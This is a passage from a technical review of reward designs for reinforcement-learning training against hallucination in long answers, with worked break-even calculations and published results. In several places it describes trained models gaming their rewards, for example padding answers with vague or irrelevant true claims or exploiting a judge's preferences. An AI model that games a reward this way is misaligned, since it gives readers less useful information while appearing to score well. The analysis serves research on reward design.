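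GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so its update hardly distinguishes between them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Copying Is Not Grounding* for models that answer questions from passages in the prompt. GRPO reinforced 75.5% of the sentences that used the model's own words to say something new that the passages supported, 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of sentences that added nothing to the question. These percentages cover only sentences whose probability changed.

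### When another claim pays

If a supported claim earns +1 and an unsupported one costs c, the total reward is

R = S − c · (T − S)

A further claim with probability p of being supported adds p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive if

p > c/(1 + c)

The break-even probability is 0.50 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.90 for c = 9, regardless of the answer's length or the accuracy of its other claims. The designer of a summed reward can therefore set the threshold directly by choosing c, which plain precision doesn't allow.

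In the earlier example, where claims become steadily less certain, the best answer has 25 claims when c = 1 and 12 when c = 3. The best answer has 9 claims under smoothed precision and 38 under F1@64.

| Answer | Supported / unsupported | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short | 5 / 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, solid | 18 / 2 | 16 | 12 |
| C, long | 30 / 10 | 20 | 0 |
| D, mostly off the subject | 19 / 1 | 18 | 16 |

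Raising c from 1 to 3 moves C from first place to last. D beats B at both settings because the sum also ignores relevance. Padding increases the summed reward even more than it increases a precision reward. Adding ten general statements, each with a 95% chance of being supported, would raise B's expected total from 16 to 25 at c = 1, but its precision only from 0.90 to about 0.92. The sum has no upper limit, so the reward needs another term to discourage irrelevant claims.

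The fixed threshold comes from adding up the verdicts, not from PPO. GRPO could use the same total as a single score. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, moving parts of the total to different tokens doesn't change which answers score highest, but it does change how easily the model can learn which claims to drop.

### Early experiments with sentence rewards

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used PPO to train T5-large, a small model by current standards, to answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. People marked the errors in about 2,800 answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on these labels:

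- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, depending on whether it is free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, with −1 for incorrect or unverifiable facts.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score.

The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Leaving completeness aside, a relevant sentence without commas adds 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) to the reward on average, where p is the probability that the factuality model accepts it. This average is positive if p exceeds 0.20. For an irrelevant sentence, p must exceed 0.80, so the relevance reward also changes the factuality threshold.

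Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the other two weights fixed. The percentages in the table are the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Relevance weight | Free of relevance errors | Free of factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
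| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

A lower relevance weight gave longer and more factual answers, because the model took more material from the passages. The thresholds are consistent with the gain in factuality, since a relevant sentence needs a 30% chance of being factual at a weight of 0.2, but only 10% at a weight of 0.4.

Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied a lot of text from the passages. Without the factuality reward, the share of factually clean sentences fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. The model tended to answer without using the passages, and it invented many details.

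These scores come from the same models that supplied the rewards, but human annotators also found fewer factual errors after this training than after PPO with one preference score per answer. The two methods differ in what the reward measures as well as where in the answer it is applied, so the comparison doesn't show that placement reduced the errors.

An experiment on toxic text in the same paper better isolates the effect of reward placement. GPT-2 received either a single score for the whole text or a reward after each sentence, equal to the change in the toxicity score that the sentence caused. These changes add up to the whole-text score apart from a constant, so both setups rewarded the same thing. Average maximum toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single score, averaged over three runs. But the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and toxicity may be easier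 to locate than a factual error.

### Truthfulness and informativeness

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, applied PPO to individual claims. In their method, RLFH, the model in training also serves as the verifier. It splits its answer into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and rates its importance to the question from 1 to 5. With the published settings, the two rewards are

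truthfulness = f(verdict) · |g(importance)|

informativeness = 1.2 · log(1 + max(−0.9, sum of g over the sentence's claims))

The last token of each claim receives the truthfulness reward, while informativeness is calculated for each sentence. The functions f and g are lookup tables that the researchers set by hand. The table gives the values of f for the two models they trained.

| Verdict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
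| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Supported, with a hedge such as "probably" | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Without evidence | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Contradicted, with a hedge | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Contradicted | −1.7 | −2.2 |

For a claim that will be either supported or contradicted, the break-even based on truthfulness alone is 0.79 for Qwen and 0.92 for Llama. Assuming the logarithm is natural, including informativeness lowers it to 0.40 for Qwen and 0.57 for Llama when the claim has an importance of 4 and stands alone in a new sentence. For a second such claim in the same sentence, the break-even is 0.56 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama, so the formula gives more reward for spreading claims over several sentences.

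In both settings, hedging a claim lowers the reward by 0.1 if the claim is supported and raises it by 0.2 if it is not. Hedging therefore increases the expected reward when the claim has less than a two-thirds chance of being supported.

RLFH can also penalise padding. A true but useless claim that is alone in its sentence and has an importance of 1 earns −0.18 with the Qwen settings and −0.11 with the Llama settings. But if the model rates the claim as supplementary, with an importance of 2, it earns 0.16 and 0.68 respectively. Answer D's score would therefore depend on how strictly the model rates the relevance of its own statements.

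### Does a separate reward for each claim help?

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested on biographies without training on them. They also ran versions that combined the feedback into one reward per sentence or per answer. For the final test, they used FActScore with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier.

| Model and reward placement | Precision on Biography | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Questions answered |
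| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before training | 46.7% | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| Qwen, one reward per answer | 49.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
| Qwen, one per sentence | 50.6% | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64% |
| Qwen, one per claim | 52.3% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |
| Llama, before training | 48.7% | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% |
| Llama, one reward per answer | 51.6% | 15.9 | 9.3 | 88% |
| Llama, one per sentence | 52.0% | 17.1 | 10.8 | 92% |
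| Llama, one per claim | 55.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |

Rewarding each claim separately gave the highest precision for both models and the highest average over three test sets (66.8% for Qwen and 68.6% for Llama, against 65.1% and 64.7% with one reward per answer). Both models also refused more biography requests with claim rewards than with either of the other reward placements. If the claim counts cover only answered questions, Qwen's correct claims per question asked fell by about a third during training, from 15.3 to 10.4.

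The evidence is less clear for Llama. Its average counts imply a precision of about 63% with one reward per answer and 61% with one per claim, but the reported precision is higher with one per claim. The calculation is rough because the column of correct facts leaves out irrelevant ones and the reported figures average each answer's precision. The study also reports no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

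The choice of verifier affected the number of claims more than placement did. When Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's claims during training, Llama's biographies had 6.8 correct claims, compared with 17.3 when Llama judged itself. Precision was slightly higher, at 57.1%. Llama probably made fewer claims because Qwen accepted fewer of them. Penalties were about ten times the size of the reward for a supported claim, so even a small increase in rejections gives many claims a negative expected reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model judging itself may approve its own mistakes.

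### Claim and sentence rewards with GRPO

GRPO can also use rewards for parts of an answer, for example at the end of each reasoning step, as the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes. Recent studies have adapted GRPO in several ways to reward sentences and claims.

Pham and colleagues calculate an advantage for each sentence by comparing it with all the sentences sampled for the same question. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, a sentence has a positive expected advantage only when its chance of being supported is above the group's average. This threshold rises and falls with the share of supported sentences in the group, much as it does under S/T.

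A plain sentence reward of this kind made all four of their models copy more from the passages. Their full method gives no credit to sentences that are copied or add nothing to the question. With this method, 2.9% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported by the passages, averaged over five test sets. Using one advantage per answer instead raised this to 4.0%, but the number of supported sentences the model wrote itself also rose, from 3.0 to 3.3 per answer. The version with one advantage per answer was run only once.

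Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, keep one advantage per answer but add up its claims:

R = (z₁ − ε) + (z₂ − ε) + … + (z_T − ε)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. With their ε of 0.6, a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one −0.6, so a claim breaks even at a 0.60 probability of being correct, whatever the answer's length. An answer that fails a check for relevance, format or similar requirements gets −1. With ε = 1, a correct claim earns nothing, so no claim can raise the reward, as under the binary reward. Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model conservative and lowered recall.

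Their Llama-3.1-8B model reached a precision of 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on Biography, compared with 79.4% and 47.1% for the Meta study's model, which started from the same Llama model. Most of the gain came before training with the summed reward, as an earlier stage that used DPO to train the model's confidence estimates had already brought precision to 89.8% and 64.7%. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the evaluation used their model's own list of claims, while VeriScore extracted the claims for the Meta model.

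Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, go below the level of the sentence. Their reward scores the final answer as right or wrong and adds the average score of the facts in the model's reasoning. GRPO turns the total into an advantage A, which FARCA then adjusts for the tokens that state each fact:

new advantage = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

The factual score r ranges from −1 to +1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, estimates how reliable the verdict is. To set w, the program removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the fact again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, so w is low.

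Suppose an answer has an advantage of −1, and one of its facts has r = 0.8 and w = 0.75. The new advantage for that fact is −0.25 + 0.60 = +0.35, so the update reinforces a true fact inside a poor answer. During training, such adjustments reversed the sign of the advantage for 10.7% of the passages that stated facts.

When Xie and colleagues instead spread the adjustment over whole sentences, the average score on four hallucination benchmarks fell from 25.4 to 24.4. This supports placing the adjustment precisely, but the benchmarks mainly test short answers and the method checks facts in the reasoning, so it may work differently on the claims of a long answer.

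Two other projects used feedback on individual claims or details. *Features as Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for correcting or retracting single invented details, using scores from probes of a model's internal activity. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system chose among 32 samples, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself hallucinating less. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used claim checks in GRPO to train a model to write medical notes. In evaluations by GPT-5, the resulting notes did better on completeness and brevity, but there was little difference in factuality.

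### PPO and GRPO on the same reward

None of these studies compares PPO and GRPO on the same factuality reward. Wen and colleagues mention GRPO as a less compute-intensive option for RLFH but didn't test it. In the closest comparison, from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a factuality reward for each reasoning step worked almost as well with Reinforce++ as with GRPO, but neither algorithm uses a value model. Outside factuality, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a reward of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle after 250 steps. That task scores only the final result, so it doesn't test how well PPO uses a reward for each claim.

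RLFH raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision on biographies by 7 points with PPO, and the Meta study raised it by 21 points with GRPO, but these gains aren't directly comparable. Before this training, the model scored 48.7% in the RLFH evaluation and 25.9% in the Meta study's, and the two studies also used different training questions and rewards.

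## Stability and cost of training under each reward

Final scores don't show whether training was stable. "Stable" can mean that the reward rises and stays high, that answer length settles instead of growing or collapsing, or that the model keeps its other abilities, such as following instructions or writing code. In the strictest sense, training is stable if a second run with a different random seed gives much the same result. The seed determines the order of the questions and the words the model samples.

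| Study | Reward during training | Length during training | Other abilities | Repeated seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta study | no curve | curve | win rate on factual questions only | none reported |
| Binary RAR study | no curve | before and after only | ten benchmarks | none reported |
| KLCF study | curves | curve | win rate on factual questions only | none reported |

All three papers report one figure per setting, with no range across seeds. The closest substitute for repeated runs is to compare results from the same reward on several models. Li and colleagues trained raw Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LongWiki precision rose by 12.8, 11.7 and 7.9 points respectively. Recall rose by 10.4, 2.0 and 14.8 points. Both measures improved each time, but the recall gain varied a lot, which could be due to either model size or chance. A difference of two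 or three points between two rewards, each trained once, might not appear in a second run.

### When every answer gets the same score

Under a binary reward, a question gives GRPO no learning signal if all the answers pass or all of them fail. Only a KL penalty, if training includes one, still affects the model's updates.

In the earlier example, where each of an answer's 30 claims has a 10% risk of contradiction, an answer passes 4.2% of the time, so all eight answers in a group fail about 71% of the time. The table shows the share of wasted groups for other pass rates, assuming the answers pass or fail independently.

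| Chance that an answer passes | Groups of eight with identical scores |
| --- | --- |
| 4.2% | 71% |
| 23% | 12% |
| 47% | 1% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 88% | 36% |
| 95% | 66% |

Groups are most useful when about half the answers pass. A successful run eventually wastes many groups too, because all eight answers pass.

At a pass rate of 4.2%, fewer than five of the 16 questions in each of the Binary RAR study's training steps would contribute to learning on average. No question would contribute in about 0.4% of steps, so learning would slow down but not stop. With the Meta study's groups of four answers, 84% of questions would contribute nothing. A team would need 54 answers per question to get both passing and failing answers 90% of the time.

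The waste is worst on hard questions. In the earlier mix, each claim has a 1% risk of contradiction for well-known people and a 19% risk for obscure ones. With 30-claim answers, about 9% of groups for the well-known people would have identical scores, compared with 99% for the obscure ones. The model would learn almost nothing about the obscure people unless its answers about them were already short.

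The Binary RAR team doesn't report how often all the answers in a group got the same score, but a footnote suggests this happened quite a lot. The team didn't use the binary reward to make DPO pairs because zero-or-one scores made this inefficient on many prompts, presumably since all the stored answers often had the same score. Even so, unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell by about three quarters, so enough groups must have had mixed scores for the model to learn.

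Short-answer experiments give mixed evidence on sparse rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards with three seeds each, and the all-or-nothing exact-match reward did worst at every seed. In *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), exact match also removed most of the gain from training. With a more lenient judge, however, training only on questions that the model had failed in all 128 earlier samples still produced about 83% of the full gain.

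In principle, PPO avoids the problem of identical scores because its baseline comes from the value model. If that model predicts a 4% chance of passing, eight failed answers each score 0.04 below the prediction and still cause a small update. But accuracy differed little when Yang and colleagues trained models on short questions with the same binary reward under GRPO and PPO. Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.4% with both, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 34.1% with GRPO and 32.5% with PPO.

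### When tiny differences count as large ones

A fractional reward such as precision rarely gives every answer in a group the same score, but GRPO can learn from meaningless differences between the scores. For example, if a group has two answers with precisions of 0.90 and 0.91, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

A gap of 0.01 is well within the verifier's margin of error. In a 30-claim answer, changing one verdict moves precision by 0.033, more than three times that gap. A longer answer with the same number of unsupported claims can also score about 0.01 higher, since 18 supported claims out of 20 give a precision of 0.900 and 20 out of 22 give 0.909.

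The problem probably gets worse as training goes on. Li and colleagues report that their model's choice of words became less random early in the run and stayed that way, which would make the answers in a group more alike. As the real differences between answers shrink, verifier mistakes account for more of the remaining differences, and the division scales them up.

The Meta study doesn't divide, so its advantages would be −0.005 and +0.005. The Binary RAR team, which compared VeriScore precision with its own reward, gives only the GRPO formula with the division, so some of the instability the team attributes to continuous rewards may come from the division. A VeriScore run without the division would have tested this.

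### Are binary rewards less noisy?

The Binary RAR team says that its reward gives "a cleaner, less noisy training signal". This is doubtful as a general claim about binary rewards. If a verifier checks claims one at a time and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, a fully correct 30-claim answer gets a binary score of 0 about 45% of the time, while its measured precision falls by only 0.02 on average.

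However, dividing by the standard deviation cancels much of this benefit. If all eight answers in a group are flawless, false alarms make their scores differ about 99% of the time under either reward. GRPO then rescales those differences to the same overall size, so the model gets an equally large and meaningless update under both. Without the division, the typical advantage from false alarms would be about 0.03 under precision and 0.5 under the all-or-nothing score.

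The table shows how often the noise hides a real difference between a flawless 30-claim answer and a flawed one of the same length. It assumes the same 2% rate of false alarms and a verifier that catches every real error.

| Wrong claims in the flawed answer | Reward | Flawless answer scores higher | Tie | Flawed answer scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Precision | 71% | 22% | 7% |
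| 1 | All-or-nothing | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 3 | Precision | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| 3 | All-or-nothing | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Precision ranks the better answer higher more often than the binary reward does, especially when the other answer has several errors. The binary reward produces many ties but never ranks the flawed answer higher, as long as the verifier catches the error. Binary RAR's claim that its reward is "less noisy" is reasonable if that means fewer reversed rankings, but by calculation, precision gives a good answer a more reliable reward.

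The study's verifier reads the whole answer once instead of checking each claim separately, so it doesn't have 30 separate chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly failed 5% of flawless answers regardless of length, 95% would pass, compared with 55% in the claim-by-claim example. A long answer probably gives the verifier more to misread, but the false-alarm rate needn't grow as fast as it does with separate checks. The study doesn't report the verifier's error rate, so the actual advantage is unknown.

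The Meta study gives no error rate for its training verifier either. Li and colleagues did test theirs:

- The model that compares answers with the checklist was right on 73 of 81 English test questions (90%) and 129 of 147 Chinese ones (88%). The team used the same test sets to choose the final version of the model, so these figures may be slightly too high.
- The truthfulness models were right on 82% to 83% of test claims at all three sizes. The correct labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

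Error rates like these would make a claim-by-claim binary reward almost useless. If a verifier wrongly rejected 10% of correct claims, only 4% of fully correct 30-claim answers would pass. The KLCF reward averages over many items, so a few wrong verdicts affect it less.

A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. Yang and colleagues checked for this in their short-answer work by having people label 200 outputs. Their judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of outputs from before training and 95% of those from after, which suggests the models hadn't learned to exploit its mistakes. None of the three long-answer studies reports a similar check.

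Li and colleagues also tried to reduce noise by having their truthfulness model score only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover. On LongWiki, precision hardly changed (54.8% compared with 55.2%), but recall fell from 0.681 to 0.643. The win rate on Factory fell from 65.5% to 56.2%. They attribute these declines to gaps in the checklist and to the narrower range of claims that the model scores.

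### Length and reward curves

In the Meta study, the lengths of the reasoning and the answers rose sharply early in GRPO, then levelled off and fluctuated. The team suggests that the model first learned to give more detail and then refined its reasoning and answers to improve precision and relevance. The length curve shows that the model didn't collapse into brief answers in that run, but the later refinement can't be confirmed from it because the team doesn't plot precision or relevance over time.

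The Meta team also says that fine-tuning the model on worked examples before GRPO stabilised training and led to better answers. It doesn't show a curve for a run without this step, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The table uses data from Appendix B.2 of the KLCF study to show how each part of the reward changed when the team trained the raw 14-billion-parameter model. The last column multiplies each change by that part's weight in the total reward.

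| Part of the reward | Start | End | Weight | Added to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist recall | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Checklist precision | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| General quality | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.070 |
| Format | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 |

None of these parts collapsed. About 60% of the early answers broke the required format, judging by the average penalty of −0.6. Learning that format accounted for about 72% of the rise in the total reward, and the three factual parts for only about a fifth. A smoothly rising total can therefore be weak evidence of better factuality, so it helps that the team plotted the parts separately.

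Total response length grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then leveled off. The length penalty stayed near zero, which means most answers remained below or close to the 850-token limit. The team attributes the growth mainly to the recall reward. The reasoning before the answer became shorter in this run, but its length hardly changed in runs that started from the distilled model.

The model also stayed close to its starting point, even though these runs had no KL penalty. KL divergence rose slowly to about 0.005 and levelled off. The binary reward, by contrast, led to short, empty answers in the test with a weak KL penalty. The KLCF reward has its own incentive for coverage and a separate quality score, so it depends less on the penalty.

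### Stopping when other abilities decline

The Binary RAR team stopped a run if a checkpoint's (a saved version of the model) score fell by more than 10% on any general benchmark. Runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but the team stopped those with the VeriScore reward at 1,000 to prevent further decline. This is the most direct evidence that training is more stable with the binary reward, because the model trained with it kept its other abilities for twice as many steps.

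According to the published scores, the rule didn't keep every model within the limit. After VeriScore training, Qwen3-8B was 23% below its starting score on AlpacaEval and 20% below on ArenaHard, another set of user requests scored by a judge model. After training on a general quality judge's ratings, Qwen3-4B was 14% below its starting score on an instruction-following test. The team may have stopped those runs after the drop and kept the latest checkpoint, or tested checkpoints too rarely to catch the decline early. An earlier VeriScore checkpoint might have kept more general ability, probably with a smaller gain in factuality.

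The 10% limit is relative, so a smaller drop in points stops the run on benchmarks with low starting scores. Qwen3-8B started at 18.7 on ArenaHard and 92.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The run would stop after a fall of 1.9 points on ArenaHard, compared with 9.3 on GSM8K. Chance variation on one low-scoring benchmark could therefore end a run.

The final results use the same ten benchmarks, so the general-ability scores aren't an independent test of the finished models. The team describes tuning the KL penalty only for the binary reward, and a stronger penalty might have let the VeriScore runs continue longer.

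### What the checks cost

Scoring answers can take much longer than writing them. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer because it runs most of its steps one after another. The Meta team sent all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor in one batch, batched the verification requests too, and ran the web searches in parallel. This reduced the average to under five seconds.

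The faster version still needs a lot of hardware. It ran on 32 H100 GPUs, the same number the team used to update the model, and another eight generated answers. It also doesn't reduce the number of searches. With four answers to each of 4,000 questions and 30 to 40 claims per answer, one pass through the data takes roughly half a million Google queries.

The Binary RAR study runs its searches before training and makes one verifier call per answer. The team reports two to four times the throughput of VeriScore, depending on answer length, with four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s. Most of this speedup comes from checking the whole answer at once. A binary reward based on separate claim checks would need about as much compute as a precision reward, since the verifier would do the same work and only the scoring formula would differ.

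Li and colleagues compared three rewards on the same 50 answers, using two H100s and models of the same size for each.

| Reward | One request at a time | In parallel | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 55,666 | 5,702 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 335,910 | 3,443 |
| KLCF | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,458 | 855 |

On average, VeriScore makes fewer searches per answer than FActScore but processes six times as much text, and the two take almost the same time when run in parallel.

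In full training on 16 H100s, calculating the KLCF reward took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, an 8.3-fold reduction. The paper gives this reduction as 5.4-fold, but that is the ratio for the whole step (212 seconds compared with 1,141), which also includes 35 seconds for writing the answers and about 50 for everything else.

KLCF also needs about 20 hours of preparation on four H100s to build the checklists and train the checking models. It saves 929 seconds per step compared with FActScore, so a run makes up that time after 78 steps. The published settings imply about 413 steps for the 14-billion-parameter model, which would take 24 hours with KLCF and 131 with FActScore. Including preparation, a single run would be about three times as fast with KLCF.

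The team says it can reuse the checklists and checking models for any number of runs and for models of other sizes. Reuse on the same model is straightforward, but training a new model would probably require repeating at least some of the preparation. Each checklist contains facts that one particular model produced, and the team itself prepared separate checklists and truthfulness models for each of its three model sizes.

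The FActScore times also include delays from an outside search service. A local copy of Wikipedia, like the one the KLCF team built during preparation, would remove those delays, but the verifier would still process more than 50,000 tokens per answer.

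## Fractional and binary rewards tested side by side

Comparing rewards across studies is risky because they use different models, questions and verifiers. Two studies avoid this problem by training the same models with both a fractional reward based on VeriScore and the binary reward. The Binary RAR study found that the binary reward reduced hallucinations more and did less harm to general answers. Luo and colleagues retested the two rewards as baselines for the CAG study and found almost no difference between them.

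### Hallucination rates in the Binary RAR study

The table gives hallucination rates for two sizes of Qwen3. For fine-tuning and DPO, the team sampled eight answers per question and scored them with VeriScore. Fine-tuning used the highest-scoring answer, and DPO used the pair with the largest gap in scores. The judge reward is a model's rating of general quality from 0 to 10.

| Training | 8B: Biography | 8B: WildHallucination | 8B: average | 4B: Biography | 4B: WildHallucination | 4B: average |
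| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 43.9% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, judge reward | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 82.6% | 53.7% | 68.1% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% |

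The binary reward gave the lowest rate in every column, but its lead over VeriScore varies a lot. For the 8B model, the two rewards nearly tie on WildHallucination, so almost all of the 3.1-point difference in the averages comes from Biography. For the 4B model, the binary reward leads by 14.6 points on Biography and 3.7 on WildHallucination.

The paper's introduction presents the 8B model's fall from 76.2% to 45.8% as its result for long answers, but these figures are from Biography alone. They make the lead over VeriScore look about twice as large as it is on average.

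The break-even probability may explain why the gap is larger on Biography. Under S/T, it equals the answer's current precision, which for the 8B model started at about 24% on Biography and 52% on WildHallucination. Adding a claim with a one-in-three chance of being supported would therefore raise the expected score of a typical biography but lower that of a typical WildHallucination answer. The binary reward doesn't encourage adding the claim in either case. This explanation is only partial, because the break-even probability under S/T rises as the model improves.

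The final test doesn't seem to favour the binary reward. The VeriScore reward and the final test used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims, although with different models. The VeriScore runs therefore trained on a reward much closer to the final metric, and the binary runs still did better. But the VeriScore runs had only half as many training steps, because the Binary RAR team stopped them early to protect other abilities.

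The team analyzed claim counts only for the binary reward, which left the number of supported claims in the 8B model's biographies almost unchanged. The VeriScore model may have made more or fewer supported claims, so the comparison can't show which reward gave readers more correct information.

Online training made a larger difference than the choice between these two rewards. Measured with VeriScore, the 8B model's average was 12.8 points lower with GRPO than with DPO, and switching to the binary reward lowered it by another 3.1 points. For the 4B model, the corresponding drops were 11.8 and 9.2 points.

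The judge reward increased hallucinations in both models. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, so a model could increase its reward far more by writing fuller answers than by fixing mistakes.

### Effects on general answers

The case for the binary reward depends as much on the model's general ability as on its factuality. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

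| Model and reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | IFEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 41.7 | 12.6 | 86.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 38.4 | 11.7 | 86.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 43.0 | 12.5 | 84.7 | 58.2 |

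The 8B model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval with the VeriScore reward and 0.8 with the binary one. These scores are adjusted for judges' preference for longer answers. With the binary reward, the unadjusted score also barely changed, from 59.4 before training to 59.3 after, so the adjustment doesn't explain the small loss.

The 4B model lost only 3.3 points with VeriScore, so the evidence of serious harm comes mainly from one training run, with the 8B model. The study lists a KL penalty three times as strong for the 4B model as for the 8B model. If the team used the same settings for every reward, the stronger penalty may have protected the 4B model's general answers, and the 8B model's large loss could be partly due to its weaker penalty.

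Scores on unrelated tasks roughly indicate how much results vary by chance. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the binary reward raised the 8B model's score by 4.0 points and lowered the 4B model's by 2.4. Factuality training would not obviously cause either change. A three-point change on AlpacaEval could therefore be chance, but a 12.5-point fall is much less likely to be.

Training with the VeriScore reward gave higher IFEval scores than training with the binary reward, by 3.5 points for the 8B model and 1.3 points for the 4B model.

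### A larger gap on short answers

The same models also answered short questions, with instructions to say "I don't know" when unsure. PopQA questions are about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA questions are graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the share of questions they answered wrongly.

| Training | 8B: PopQA | 8B: GPQA | 4B: PopQA | 4B: GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
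| Before training | 71.2% | 50.0% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| VeriScore reward | 43.6% | 41.1% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary reward | 26.8% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 37.3% |

(The abstract gives the binary reward's improvement for the 8B model as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers. Those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.)

The binary reward has a clear advantage here because it gives full credit for "I don't know". The study doesn't explain how its VeriScore reward treated such answers.

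After binary training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its correct answers therefore fell only from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the instructions required a guess, accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%), so the model hadn't forgotten the facts.

### What each VeriScore baseline contained

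Both studies name the Meta study as the source of their fractional reward, but neither fully reproduced its method.

| | Meta study | Binary RAR study's baseline | CAG study's baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | S/(T+1) | share of supported claims | S/T |
| Detail term | λ · log(1+S), with λ = 0 in the main model | no mention | λ · log(1+S), λ not given |
| Relevance term | judge's preference, μ = 0.1 | no mention | judge's assessment, μ not given |
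| Evidence | web search for each claim | four stored passages per claim | not given |
| GRPO advantage | reward minus group mean | also divides by the standard deviation | also divides by the standard deviation |

The VeriScore baseline reward in the Binary RAR paper was almost certainly precision alone, although the paper never gives a formula for it. For fine-tuning and DPO, the paper describes the score as the percentage of correct claims. When it introduces the conflict-only variant, it contrasts the share of claims without a contradiction with the share of supported claims. Neither the main text nor the appendix on rewards mentions a term for detail or relevance.

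If the VeriScore reward in the Binary RAR study had no relevance term, the study didn't test the reward that the Meta team recommends. The Binary RAR team found that its VeriScore model added correct but irrelevant facts and replaced informative details with general statements. The Meta team's relevance term had largely corrected the same problem with little loss of precision. Adding that term to the Binary RAR comparison would probably have reduced the gap on AlpacaEval, though the binary reward might well have kept its lead on factuality.

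The stored evidence could also have hurt the VeriScore baseline. If the model makes a true claim that the stored pages don't cover, precision falls but the binary reward stays the same. The pages are more likely to support general statements than specific ones, so gaps in the evidence could have pushed the VeriScore model towards the vague writing that the team criticises. The Meta study ran a separate web search for each claim, which would leave fewer such gaps.

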